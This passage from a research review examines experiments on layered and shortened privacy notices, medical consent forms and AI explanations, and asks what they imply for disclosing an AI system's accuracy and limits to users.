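A summary can also help when the alternative is a bare link. In an experiment with 1,812 people buying a T-shirt from an imaginary shop, those who saw only a link to the terms and conditions answered an average of 3.4 of eight questions correctly. The average rose to 4.6 when four key terms were summarised beside the link. A layered notice thus looks helpful or harmful depending on what it replaces, since the T-shirt page showed facts that were otherwise behind a link, while the pet insurance page put facts behind headings.

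Summaries sometimes draw attention away from the terms they leave out. The T-shirt summaries did not lower scores on those terms, perhaps because few people had been reading them. But in an experiment with a mobile phone contract, everybody saw the full terms on the page. Adding a summary table above them raised scores by 7.3% on the questions the table answered and lowered scores by 6.9% on the rest, with no significant change overall. A company that put its AI system's strengths in a prominent summary could therefore leave readers knowing less about the weaknesses, even if those were clearly visible further down.

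On its own, cutting the phone contract from 1,440 words to 700 raised the average score by 0.04 of a question, which is indistinguishable from zero, but it made people more confident that they had understood. The summary table increased confidence further and also made people trust the company more, without significantly improving their total scores. If the team had measured only confidence and trust, the table would have looked like a clear success. Behavioural Insights Team (2019), in its guide for businesses, lists both summary tables and shorter terms under "mixed evidence".

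The pet insurance icons, by contrast, raised comprehension and lowered trust. The team suggests that the icons, one of which included a pound sign, made it clearer that the company could earn money from people's data. If so, the fall in trust was a sign that the disclosure had worked. But they also note that the pop-ups used the same words without lowering trust, so people may simply have disliked the icons.

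### Standard formats

Privacy Finder, the most successful format in McDonald and colleagues' study, did far better than the others on the hardest question, which was about telemarketing. With IBM's policy, 82% of Privacy Finder readers answered it correctly, against 42% of those who read the prose. This is partly because the format requires companies to disclose whether they do telemarketing, whereas IBM said only in its prose policy that it might use information "for marketing purposes". It may also be because the researchers had removed the format's layers. On the live website, readers had to click to expand the details, and earlier tests had shown that they rarely did, so the researchers put everything on one page for the experiment.

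Companies could still make information easier or harder to find in standardised notices. Walmart and O'Reilly had identical opt-out practices, but 79% of readers found O'Reilly's opt-out link and only 51% found Walmart's. O'Reilly had added a second link in the free text at the end of its report.

Patrick Kelley, one of McDonald's co-authors, then led a test of a standardised table modelled on food nutrition labels. IGERT's *Standardized format for privacy policies*, a summary from an American research training programme, describes an online study of 789 people that compared the table and two shorter variants with full-text and layered policies. The standardised versions significantly improved participants' accuracy, speed and enjoyment. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether these improvements were large enough to matter.

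More recent evidence suggests a small effect. Méndez and Such (2026), in *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, gave British adults the real privacy policy of either OpenAI or TikTok in one of five formats. One was their own invention, "scrollytelling", which kept the full text on one side of the screen while an animated story unfolded on the other as the reader scrolled. It showed data flowing from the user to the company and on to advertisers, and highlighted the policy passage that described each step. Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds with the policy, then answered eight true-or-false questions with the policy still available. The analysis covered 454 people.

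Estimated accuracy was 75.5% with scrollytelling, 73.6% with plain text and 78.1% with an interactive nutrition label. Only the label was reliably better than scrollytelling, and only by 2.5 percentage points. Scrollytelling mainly made reading more pleasant. Its readers rated their engagement 0.65 points higher on a five-point scale than plain-text readers did, and their mental effort 0.63 points lower. More people might therefore choose to read a policy in this format, but the experiment could not show this because it required everyone to read.

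One of the five formats was in effect a layered notice, with the nutrition label on top and a link to the full policy below. With this format, 90% of participants opened the full text, compared with about 10% in the pet insurance experiment. Yet they answered 75.6% of questions correctly, which was no better than with scrollytelling and slightly worse than with the label without the link. Opening the second layer evidently doesn't guarantee that people learn more. However, the label already displayed passages from the policy when people hovered over a cell, so the full text may have added little.

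### Attention, invited and enforced

A gentler way to increase reading is to change how people are invited to read. In another of its experiments, the Behavioural Insights Team asked 1,832 people to imagine signing up to a retailer's website. With an ordinary link, 16% opened the privacy policy. Adding the label "5 min read" raised that to about 33%, while a warning that this was their last chance to read the policy before signing up led to an increase of about seven percentage points. Two thirds of those who saw the label still didn't open the policy, even though they were paid for correct answers. Real customers open such documents far less often. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a literature review by the Behavioural Insights Team, cites a study of American households in which one or two in every thousand software shoppers looked at a licence agreement.

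Comprehension also rose in this experiment, but extra reading can hardly explain the gain. A message that addressed people by name and told them they were in control led only about four more people per hundred to read the policy, yet average scores rose by 22%. To produce the whole gain, each extra reader would have had to improve by more than five times the control group's average score, which is hardly possible on an eight-question quiz. Scores also differed between groups among people who had never opened the policy. The team could not explain this difference and suggests that it may be due to chance. The result for opening rates is much more credible than the one for comprehension.

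In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested privacy notices on people who had come for another purpose and were not paid to understand them. They attached the notices to a survey about risky sexual behaviour. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes the design. Respondents saw one of six versions of the same policy, which differed in how closely they followed the recommended practices of clear titles, concrete examples, active language, good organisation and a readable font. A control group saw a blank screen. Because Ben-Shahar was already known as a critic of disclosure, the two researchers circulated a draft of their paper before collecting the data, to show that they had not fitted the design to the results.

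Simplification had little or no effect on what people understood, what they expected their rights to be, or how much they were willing to reveal. Under the deliberately alarming policy, the researchers would sell participants' answers and give them to insurance companies. Chilton said that people "were very pleased with our policy", and the group that saw a blank screen was also pleased. This is a very clear case of ritual disclosure. It doesn't contradict the British results, because the British participants knew they would be quizzed and paid for correct answers, and better presentation seems to help people who are already trying to understand.

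Even close reading may not change what people believe. The law school also describes an experiment in which Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz showed 1,441 Americans either vague or explicit excerpts from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies. There was evidence that participants had read the excerpts closely, but those who saw the vague version were as likely as those who saw the explicit one to think they had authorised practices such as automated analysis of their emails. Strahilevitz attributes this to laypeople combining the wording with their experience and existing beliefs, whereas lawyers look at the wording.

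Ma and colleagues tested a way of requiring people to pay attention, which they call "pedagogical friction": small obstacles in a consent process meant to help people learn. They recruited 293 parents of children aged three to eight to decide whether a child could use a learning website. Each parent saw the site's privacy policy in one of six forms, then took a six-question quiz from memory and needed five correct answers to pass.

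| How parents saw the policy | Median reading time | Passed first time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10 seconds | 17% | 52% |
| Key passages highlighted | 8 seconds | 19% | 54% |
| Highlights and simple explanations | 39 seconds | 21% | 54% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 70 seconds | 42% | 60% |
| Six timed pages with highlights | 55 seconds | 31% | 63% |
| Six timed pages with highlights and explanations | 51 seconds | 15% | 52% |

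The timed versions kept each page or slide on the screen for at least five seconds. The pass rate was 42% with slides and 17% with plain text, but the researchers did not report this difference as reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The only difference in pass rates they did report as reliable was between the slides and the timed pages with explanations. Average scores did not differ significantly between the six groups.

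The last two rows also suggest that enforced attention alone probably doesn't explain the pass rates. Both groups had to spend time on every page, and their median reading times were almost the same, yet one passed twice as often as the other. Either the explanations distracted people or, with about 50 parents in each group, the difference was largely luck. The slides had another advantage besides time, because they repeated the key terms as questions and answers after parents had seen the full policy, which is good preparation for a quiz on those terms.

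In three of the groups, parents who failed the quiz had to review the policy and try again, and could not consent unless they passed. Of the 113 who retook it, about two thirds improved their score but only 29 passed. Roughly half of the parents in these groups never qualified to consent. Nearly 44% of parents given the timed pages with explanations called the process a burden, compared with 17% of those given plain text. Few companies would adopt a rule like this for an app, though it might be tolerable before surgery.

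In the other three groups, parents could consent whatever their quiz score, and 97% of those who failed consented. They also seemed unaware of how little they had taken in. Half of the plain-text group spent ten seconds or less on the policy, yet when Ma and colleagues asked the group whether they had fully read it and felt they understood it, 82% of the answers were "agree" or "strongly agree".

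Layering itself produced none of the gains in these experiments. Comprehension improved most reliably when people could see a fact without clicking, and standard formats helped most when they required companies to state facts they would otherwise have left vague. Slowing readers down may also help, but Ma and colleagues changed the presentation and the timing together, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

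### Understanding a notice and relying on a system

These experiments measured whether people could answer questions about a text and what they chose immediately after seeing it, such as whether to consent or reveal personal information. Both outcomes matter for AI disclosure. Most of the quizzes came within minutes of reading, and participants in McDonald's and Méndez's studies could look up the answers. The parents in Ma's study had to answer from memory, but only a few minutes after reading.

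The trust ratings can't be used to judge calibration, because nobody established how much trust each company deserved. Méndez and Such did measure trust in real companies, before and after people read the policies, and no format changed trust reliably more than another. Many AI users will likewise have opinions about a product before they see its disclosure, and reading it once may do little to change them.

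Participants also received no advice that could turn out to be right or wrong. The parents in Ma's study explored the learning website for two minutes after deciding whether to consent, but they had no opportunity to use what they had read. To measure reliance, researchers would have to let people use a fallible system after closing the notice, and record which of its answers they accepted.

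## Trials of shorter and layered medical consent forms

Before people join a medical study, they sign a consent form that describes its purpose, procedures and risks. In the United States, the law now requires many of these forms to have two layers. Since January 2019, the Common Rule, which protects participants in research supported by federal agencies, has required consent to open with a short summary of the "key information" that would best help people understand why they might or might not want to take part (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). The form as a whole must still describe the research in sufficient detail. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates studies of drugs and medical devices, proposed a matching requirement in September 2022. It had not finalised the proposal by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the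 Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

*Characterization of key information sections in informed consent forms posted on ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that neither the rule nor the FDA's proposal lists what the first layer must contain. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research ethics, welcomed the freedom to experiment but admitted that the best solutions were "not immediately apparent". In 2024 draft guidance, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the FDA recommended a first layer of no more than a few pages, with the most common and most serious risks on the first page if possible. For complex studies, they suggested three tiers: the key information, then the other required facts arranged by topic, then extras such as a glossary and a schedule of procedures at each visit.

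These forms have some advantages over a layered privacy notice. The second layer usually follows the first in the same document, so readers don't have to search for it. An ethics committee must approve the form, so the researchers don't decide alone what goes first. When the first layer omits some risks, the draft guidance also recommends telling readers so and giving the page where they can find the rest. That might keep readers from mistaking the first layer for the whole form, as many readers of layered privacy notices mistook the short layer for the whole policy.

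### Readers offered a second layer

Perrault and McCullock (2019), in *Concise Consent Forms Appreciated—Still Not Comprehended*, applied the new rule to an online study. After reading a 71-word consent form, participants could start the study or learn more about it. All 429 chose to start. Given the sample size, probably fewer than 0.7% of similar people would open the second layer. Participants also understood only about half of the form, so even a very short first layer can fail to inform people.

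In an interview titled *Is ‘Informed Consent’ an Oxymoron?*, Perrault added that about 15% of participants wrote that they appreciated having the choice, though none of them had used it.

An online study carries little risk, so skipping the details was sensible for most of these people. Patients considering an experimental drug have more reason to read them.

### Trials that found no difference

Stunkel, Benson and colleagues (2010), in *Comprehension and Informed Consent*, compared two consent forms among 138 volunteers joining a real drug study. Some received the drug company Pfizer's standard form, and others received a concise version that was easier to read. Average comprehension was about the same in both groups, and satisfaction was high in both. But with about 70 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only fairly large differences, of roughly half a standard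 deviation or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

*A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) had thirty times as many participants. It took place within START, an international study of whether adults with HIV should begin drug treatment at once or wait. The researchers assigned each site a single form so that staff wouldn't mix up the two. The standard form, used at 77 sites, had 5,927 words. The concise form, used at another 77, had 1,821 words, almost 70% fewer. Right after signing, 4,229 participants completed a survey. Its main question was how START's researchers would decide who received early treatment, and the right answer was "a random method like flipping a coin".

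Of the participants given the standard form, 82.0% answered correctly, compared with 80.2% of those given the concise form. After adjustment for differences between sites, the rate for the concise form was 0.75 percentage points higher. The median score on the whole test was 13 out of 16 in both groups. The only clear benefit of the concise form was that fewer people found it too long (11% versus 19%) or too detailed.

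This trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new version is worse than the old one by no more than a limit set in advance. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. If the whole range is better than the limit, the new version is "non-inferior". Grady and colleagues set the limit at 7.5 percentage points worse. In START the range ran from 3.7 points worse to 5.2 points better, so the concise form was non-inferior by a comfortable margin.

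The result therefore shows that shortening the form did little or no harm. It doesn't show that shortening helped, and it makes a benefit of much more than five points unlikely. It also doesn't show that either form taught people anything. At about half of the sites, staff usually spent an hour or more explaining the study. If participants had learned everything from these conversations and read neither form, their understanding would have been the same with either form. A company that shortens its AI disclosure and reports no loss of understanding should also have to show that people were learning something from the long version.

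*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* (Matsui, Lie and colleagues, 2012) describes a smaller trial in a real genetic study in Japan. It reports that the short form compared favourably with the standard one on almost every measure, including recall, trust and the consent rate. However, Grady and colleagues count the trial among those that did not show a significant improvement in understanding.

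### Trials that found an improvement

Yu, Fischhoff and Krishnamurti (2019), in *Implementing a New Common Rule Requirement for Informed Consent*, tested a consent form designed to meet the revised Common Rule. They first asked people with asthma to rate how much each statement in a consent form would affect their willingness to join a study of an injected asthma drug. They then gave 495 other people with asthma one of five versions of the form and tested them with true-or-false questions.

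| Version | Score on the 9 items that patients rated most relevant | Score on 42 less relevant items |
|---|---|---|
| Original, about 6,000 words | 58.6% | 64.0% |
| Concise, about 2,000 words | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Concise, with a summary box on top | 65.0% | 65.1% |
| Concise, with the most relevant sections moved up | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| Concise, with each section on its own web page | 61.8% | 62.7% |

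The version with the summary box follows the Common Rule most closely, and it was the only one that did significantly better than the original on the most relevant items. The gain was about 0.6 of an item out of nine, on a test where guessing would earn 50%. The concise version without the box produced about half of that gain. Yu and colleagues compared each version only with the original, so their trial can't establish that adding a first layer to an already concise form helps. The box also contained the ten statements that patients had rated highest, so it must have repeated many of the facts that the nine items tested. That is reasonable for a summary if the nine items are what people need to know. Unlike the summary table on the phone contract described earlier, the box didn't lower scores on everything else.

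The version with separate web pages is the closest to a layered AI disclosure, because readers chose which sections to open. Yu and colleagues had anticipated that people might skip a section because they couldn't tell it was important until they had read it. The father with the symptom checker has the same problem with the 70% figure. In the trial, the web-page version scored about the same as the plain concise form.

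*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) found a larger improvement. The researchers took a 21-page form from a real study of a stroke-prevention drug and wrote two easier versions. The medium form used simpler words and shorter sentences, put the risks in tables and added timelines of clinic visits. The short form had similar features but was only three pages long, and was adapted from the FDA's draft template for a key-information summary. The researchers asked 334 American adults to imagine that they were patients considering the study. Each person read one form, then answered 14 questions without being able to look back.

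| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average test score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood random assignment | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Readers of the medium form correctly answered almost two more questions on average than readers of the long form and 1.4 more than readers of the short form, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The short form had no further layers, so its scores suggest what people learn when they stop after a good first layer. Its readers did nearly as well as the medium form's readers on the question about random assignment and 11 percentage points worse on the question about the main risk. Those two questions account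 for only about a tenth of the medium form's lead over the short form, and the other twelve account for the rest. The short form therefore taught the most prominent facts fairly well but left readers knowing less about everything else.

Almost all participants felt well informed, whichever form they had read, even though fewer than a third of those who read the long form could name the drug's most common risk.

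The 3.6-point difference in comprehension between the short and long forms was not statistically significant, but that is not evidence that the forms were equal. The data therefore don't quite support Emanuel and colleagues' conclusion that the short form produced "the same level of comprehension" as the long one, and the short form may well have been somewhat better. Grady and colleagues fixed a margin in advance to avoid this problem. Emanuel and colleagues also acknowledge that the medium form did not improve comprehension among less educated and minority participants, although the case for simpler forms rests largely on helping people who struggle with the usual ones.

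The third set of positive results concerns a consent-form template from the Strategic Initiative for Developing Capacity in Ethical Review (SIDCER). In *Improved participants’ understanding in a healthy volunteer study*, Koonrungsesomboon, Teekachunhatean and colleagues (2015) randomly gave 550 volunteers either a form based on this template or the conventional form, which an ethics committee had already approved. Volunteers given the SIDCER form understood more. The researchers later repeated the comparison within eight clinical trials and again reported better understanding.

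### Why the trials disagree

The trials differ in so many ways that no single cause of their disagreement stands out, but several are plausible. Rival schools of thought don't explain it, because Ezekiel Emanuel co-authored the 2010 trial and the START trial and led the 2026 one.

Comparing answers to one question, about how the study assigns people to treatments, helps narrow them down. Niyibizi, Speight and colleagues also asked this question in *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* (2022). Their participants, recruited online, imagined deciding whether an unconscious relative with a brain haemorrhage should join a study of two standard treatments. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the form's key-information page.

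| Trial | Form | Understood random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Grady and colleagues (real decision) | Standard | 82% |
| | Concise | 80% |
| Emanuel and colleagues (imagined decision) | Long | 57% |
| | Medium | 74% |
| | Short | 71% |
| Niyibizi and colleagues (imagined decision) | Standard first page | 44% |
| | Simplified first page | 59% |
| | Simplified first page with a line about costs | 46% |

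The START participants began much higher than the others, so a better form had less to add. The likeliest reason is that staff had talked to them. Emanuel and colleagues concede that such conversations might eliminate any difference between forms. Still, nearly one in five START participants had just joined the study without knowing that chance would decide their treatment, so the concise form had some room to help and did not. (Almost 99% of participants were satisfied with how they had learned about the study.)

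However, scores from different trials can't be compared with much confidence. Niyibizi and colleagues used one version of their form in two successive experiments, and 68% of readers understood random assignment in the first but only 44% in the second, even though both groups came from the same online platform and the second was better educated. Changing the participants thus shifted the score more than any change of form in the table. The bottom row is also hard to explain. The last two forms differed only in a statement that taking part involved no extra costs, yet the share of right answers fell by 12 points. Perhaps the extra line drew attention away from the rest of the page, but it would be rash to design a disclosure around that result.

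Readability may matter more than length. The concise START form was far shorter than the standard one but only about one school grade easier to read, because sponsors and ethics committees had resisted bigger changes. Emanuel's medium form was longer than the concise START form but nearly five grades easier than its original. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* describes two older trials that fit this pattern. In one, people retained more from a form at grade 8.7 than from one at grade 12, and in the other, they understood a sixth-grade form better than a sixteenth-grade one. One exception is a 2003 cancer trial with an expressly "easy-to-read" form, which Grady and colleagues list among the trials that found no significant improvement.

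People may also pay more attention to a consent form when the study it describes is imaginary and they are there only to test the form. Emanuel's participants knew a test was coming, and a timer on each page encouraged them to read it. People about to enter a real study may be anxious, or may have decided to join before they see any paperwork. But the SIDCER results came partly from real trials, so imagined decisions can't be the whole explanation.

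The trials also used different tests. Yu and colleagues' main score covered nine facts, most of which were in the summary box, and START's main outcome was one question with a single right answer. A test of the first layer's content will favour a layered form, while a test of the whole form will favour whichever version gets people to read the most.

The trials with imagined decisions are in one respect the better guide to AI disclosure, because Emanuel's and Yu's readers depended on the text, as do users of most apps, which have no staff to explain them. But those readers had agreed to spend time on a form, and a father with a feverish child has not. The 13.6-point gain from the medium form is probably close to the most that rewriting alone could achieve for him.

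### Layered consent for genome tests

Genetics has gone further than most of medicine in dividing consent into parts, because a single test can reveal risks of dozens of diseases, too many to explain beforehand. *Personal genome testing* describes some possible responses to this problem, including keeping such tests off the market, at least where customers would buy them without supervision, and abandoning informed consent for them altogether.

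In 2013 Bunnik and colleagues proposed a compromise, which they called a tiered-layered-staged model. Each of the three words refers to a different way of dividing the material:

- *Tiered* means that customers choose which categories of disease they want to know about.
- *Layered* means that everyone first receives the minimum that matters to all customers, and those who want more detail can ask for it.
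- *Staged* means that customers receive information at each step of the process, and can renew their consent if later science changes the meaning of their results.

Of these two kinds of form, only the layered one is tiered disclosure in the sense used here. Geneticists use "tiered" for a menu of results that patients can choose from. *Whole genome sequencing in (recurrent) glioblastoma* gives the example of an opt-in package limited to findings about diseases that doctors can treat or prevent. Patients who decline a package don't receive those results, whereas people who skip a deeper layer of a form miss only some of the explanation.

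The evidence for layering in genetics comes from clinicians' accounts of their practice, not from tests of what patients understood. Some of the Dutch clinical geneticists interviewed for *Informed consent practices for exome sequencing* described giving every patient a short, simple explanation first and then adapting the rest to that person's needs. A geneticist who sees that a patient is worried about their children can go straight to what the test might mean for the children, so the patient doesn't have to guess what the second layer contains, as they would with a link on a screen.

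Giving information in stages could be the most useful part of the consent model for AI systems. The symptom checker could show its accuracy for small children when the father enters his son's age, and show him if that figure changes after an update. This would work much like the pop-up explanations in the pet insurance experiment.

### Conversation and teach-back

If participants did learn most of what they knew from the START staff, the obvious remedy for a poor form is more conversation. Grady and colleagues cite two systematic reviews of attempts to improve understanding, by Flory and Emanuel (2004) and by Nishimura and colleagues (2013). Both found extended discussion promising, and the later review, which covered 54 interventions, also favoured modified forms.

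There is less evidence on people with low literacy, who need the most help. SOCRA's *Consent Forms in Context* describes a review in which they understood more when researchers spent more time with them, but this finding came from a single study.

Teach-back is a kind of conversation in which participants explain the study in their own words to the person who has just explained it to them. MRCT Center's *Applying Health Literacy to Informed Consents for Research* calls this the best way to help people understand. If a participant says "the doctor will pick the treatment that suits me", the researcher can correct that specific error and ask again. The parents who failed the privacy quiz could only go back to the same policy, whereas in teach-back the researcher can try a different explanation.

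Posting the consent form to people before their visit may also improve understanding, with less effort than a longer conversation. In the START data, 86% of people at sites that always did this understood random assignment, compared with 78% elsewhere. Adjusting for education, region and other differences reduced the gap to about six percentage points. Because the sites chose their own practice, the better-run ones may have been more likely to post forms. But if the effect is real, giving people time to read the form improved understanding more than cutting two thirds of its words.

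### Whether understanding changes decisions

Niyibizi and colleagues also asked people whether they would enrol their relative. In their first experiment, they rewrote the passage on who would pay for treatment if the study injured the patient. The share who understood this rose from 25% to 51%, but the share willing to enrol their relative hardly changed, from 73% to 75%. Willingness also did not differ significantly between the three versions of the key-information page.

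Yet across the first experiment, people who had misunderstood the study were much more willing to enrol their relative. Of those who got both questions about its purpose and design wrong, 94% would have done so, compared with 65% of those who got both right. Better understanding may make people more cautious, or people who read carelessly may also agree readily, although the researchers had excluded anyone who failed their attention checks. The two randomised comparisons are better evidence of what a form can do, and in them understanding improved but decisions did not change.

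People learned from the rewritten passage, so it wasn't a ritual disclosure. Their unchanged willingness to take part may also have been reasonable. The study compared two standard treatments, and according to the new passage, insurers would handle any injury like ordinary medical care, which gives people little reason to refuse.

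## Experiments that varied the depth and order of AI explanations

In these experiments, people judged an AI system itself, rather than making a single decision after seeing a privacy notice or consent form. Researchers varied how much they explained about the system or when people saw the explanation. This is the closest research to a test of tiered disclosure for AI. Most of the experiments measured how much people trusted the system, but few could show whether the system deserved that trust. None recorded both how many people opened a deeper layer and whether those people then accepted the right answers.

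### Explanations for disappointed users

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, describes a large university class in which some teaching assistants marked homework more harshly than others. The instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, which calmed the students. But they were upset again when the instructor announced the original grades together with the corrected ones.

Kizilcec turned this story into an experiment with 103 people taking an online course. They had each written an essay and marked it themselves, and several classmates had marked it too. An algorithm combined the classmates' marks, correcting for graders who were harsh, lenient or inaccurate. Kizilcec randomly varied what people read beside their final grade:

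- *Low transparency:* one sentence saying that this was the grade they had received from their peers.
- *Medium transparency:* a short paragraph explaining that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for the graders' bias and accuracy.
- *High transparency:* the same paragraph, plus each classmate's original mark and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

On the same page, people rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their classmates to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

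| Transparency | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Medium | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| High | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Learners graded more than two points below their self-assessment trusted the grading less than other learners did, except in the medium group. Kizilcec concluded that designers should reveal "not too little and not too much".

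The data only weakly support that advice. Each group had only 30 to 39 people, split between the two columns, and transparency made no significant difference to trust overall. Moving from low to medium transparency closed the gap in trust between satisfied and disappointed learners. However, about two fifths of that change came from satisfied learners trusting the grading less (3.70 rather than 4.18), which Kizilcec treats as no change.

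Kizilcec also didn't check whether each grade was right, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people's trust was calibrated. A learner who expects a 9 and gets a 5 may have written a poor essay or had careless graders, and only the individual marks could help her tell which. She would have more reason to doubt the grade if her classmates' marks were 2, 5 and 9 than if they were 5, 5 and 6. Kizilcec suggests that the marks confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing grade, and people who saw the marks did report understanding the grading less well. But some of them may have been right to lose trust. The one-sentence explanation was also slightly inaccurate, because it attributed to classmates a grade that an algorithm had adjusted.

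In a more recent experiment, detail had the opposite effect on disappointed users. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes a study by Yuan Sun and colleagues, published in 2026, in which 227 single Americans used a dating site the researchers made up. The site told everyone that it normally offered five "Top Picks", then offered them two, five or ten. People who got the promised five trusted the site without an explanation. A simple explanation increased trust among those who got ten, while those who got two needed a more detailed one. Perhaps detail backfired in the online course because it reminded people of their low marks, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

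The dating study also shows that an explanation can raise trust without calibrating it. The researchers had fixed the number of picks in advance, so the matching algorithm that people wanted to understand had not caused the surprise.

### Simple feedback first, details on request

In the dating study and the online course, explanations mattered most to people the system had surprised. This seems to favour hiding the details until someone asks for them. Interface designers call this progressive disclosure, and used it for menus and controls long before anyone applied it to explanations of AI.

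In *Progressive Disclosure*, a July 2026 guide for designers, Nielsen describes a classic 1984 test in which Carroll and Carrithers of IBM blocked the advanced functions of a commercial word processor for some beginners. These beginners learned to type a letter faster than those with the full program and scored better on a comprehension test. The others spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the restricted version prevented.

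Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure: Designing for Effective Transparency*, applied the idea to explanations. They built the E-meter, a web page that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It scores each word and adds up the scores, using the 600 words that best predicted people's moods in an earlier project. Its estimates were off by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word by its score, from green for positive to red for negative.

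Before trying either version, the 74 participants expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate than the plain gauge, although both used the same algorithm. After writing at least 100 words with each, they trusted the two about equally, and exactly half preferred each. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference in effort. Others noticed mistakes. One had used "isolated" to express the most negative thought in the text, but the E-meter marked it as unimportant. The plain gauge would have made the same mistake, but the user wouldn't have seen it. About a quarter of those who preferred the gauge said it took the whole context into account, which it couldn't do.

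Springer and Whittaker concluded that users may benefit from simplified initial feedback that "hides potential system errors" and helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. Users who wanted more detail could press a button marked "How was this rating calculated?" The first press would show a one-sentence explanation, the second the most influential words, and the third more words. Further presses could show where the data came from and how the model worked.

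This advice may well keep users satisfied, but it works against calibration. Hiding a word processor's advanced functions prevents errors, because beginners can't misuse a function they can't reach, but hiding an AI system's errors leaves them in place. Without the colours, the E-meter was just as inaccurate, and its users had less evidence of that. Some also credited it with abilities it lacked. A user who thinks the E-meter understands context will believe its rating of "I was hardly happy", which a program that scores single words could easily misread.

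However, showing every detail can mislead people. When Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students, several were puzzled that the E-meter gave the word "I" a slightly negative score. The score looked like a mistake, but earlier research had linked frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood. Users had no good way to tell apparent errors like this from the real ones that the colours exposed. A better first layer might simply give the rating's typical error, about 16 points.

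Progressive disclosure also relies on people knowing when to ask. Springer and Whittaker expect users to settle for a rough idea of the system unless they care deeply about the decision or something looks badly wrong. That suits the E-meter, because people know how they felt and can see when the reading doesn't match. Springer and Whittaker acknowledge that ordinary users are less able to judge a medical diagnosis, yet they recommend the same design for software that predicts patients' risk of disease. A father who expects to keep his son at home won't see anything wrong if the symptom checker mistakenly recommends it, so he is more likely to investigate a correct answer that surprises him than a wrong one he expected.

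The interviews could not measure how often people would ask, because pressing the button was part of the session. The proposal for further layers came from one student's reaction. After seeing the coloured words, the student pointed at the button again and asked for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

Nielsen's guide is inconsistent about what to hide. It tells designers to put prices, risks and privacy terms on the first screen because people need them before they commit. The chance that an AI's answer is wrong is surely one of those risks for someone about to act on it, but the guide also recommends that an AI system "surface the answer, and disclose the error bars on request".

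Nielsen also recommends stopping at two levels and guesses that each additional level halves the chance that people will find its contents. If half of the remaining E-meter users made each successive press, one in eight would make the third press.

### Summary or detail, at once or in steps

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested progressive disclosure separately from the amount of detail. Their explanations described the data used to train an AI system. The 32 participants read either summaries or detailed explanations, shown either all at once or progressively. They then assessed the system's strengths and weaknesses, and rated its fairness, their trust in it, how well they understood it and how much mental effort the task took.

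Detailed explanations increased trust, perceived fairness and perceived understanding. They took more effort, but participants still preferred them. Progressive disclosure made people feel they had learned more but did not effectively reduce the effort. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, also report that progressive disclosure had no meaningful effect on trust or perceived understanding, and that even detailed explanations took only moderate effort, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

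Anik's web page about the project, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, describes progressive disclosure more favourably. According to the page, users preferred the summaries, but those who received the details progressively wrote the best critiques and reported about as little effort as those who read summaries. The published abstract contradicts the page on both effort and preference, and the later paper by Anik and Bunt agrees with the abstract. The published finding that progressive disclosure did not reliably make detailed explanations easier to process should therefore stand.

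Both accounts of the effort could still come from the same data. According to the web page, each participant saw only one of the four versions, which would mean about eight people per version. Groups this small can differ considerably without the difference being statistically significant, and somebody might then describe their effort as "comparable". Even a comparison of 16 people with 16 has a good chance of detecting only very large differences, of about one standard deviation. The experiment might therefore have missed a useful reduction in effort from progressive disclosure. The benefits of detail are also uncertain, because small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

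The experiment also cannot show whether the additional trust was justified. Participants made no consequential decisions, and a long description of poor training data ought to lower trust. Anik and Bunt worry that detail may create an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand a system better than they do. They consider the critiques only a weak check on this, because participants drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. They also saw participants attend to some parts of the detailed explanations and overlook others, possibly because they were looking for support for their first impressions.

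People's preferences are also an unreliable guide. In *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (2026), Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach developed questionnaires on how transparent a technology seems to its users and how much transparency they want. They caution that users who don't understand what a technology is doing may not feel that anything is missing. Such users would have no reason to open another layer of explanation.

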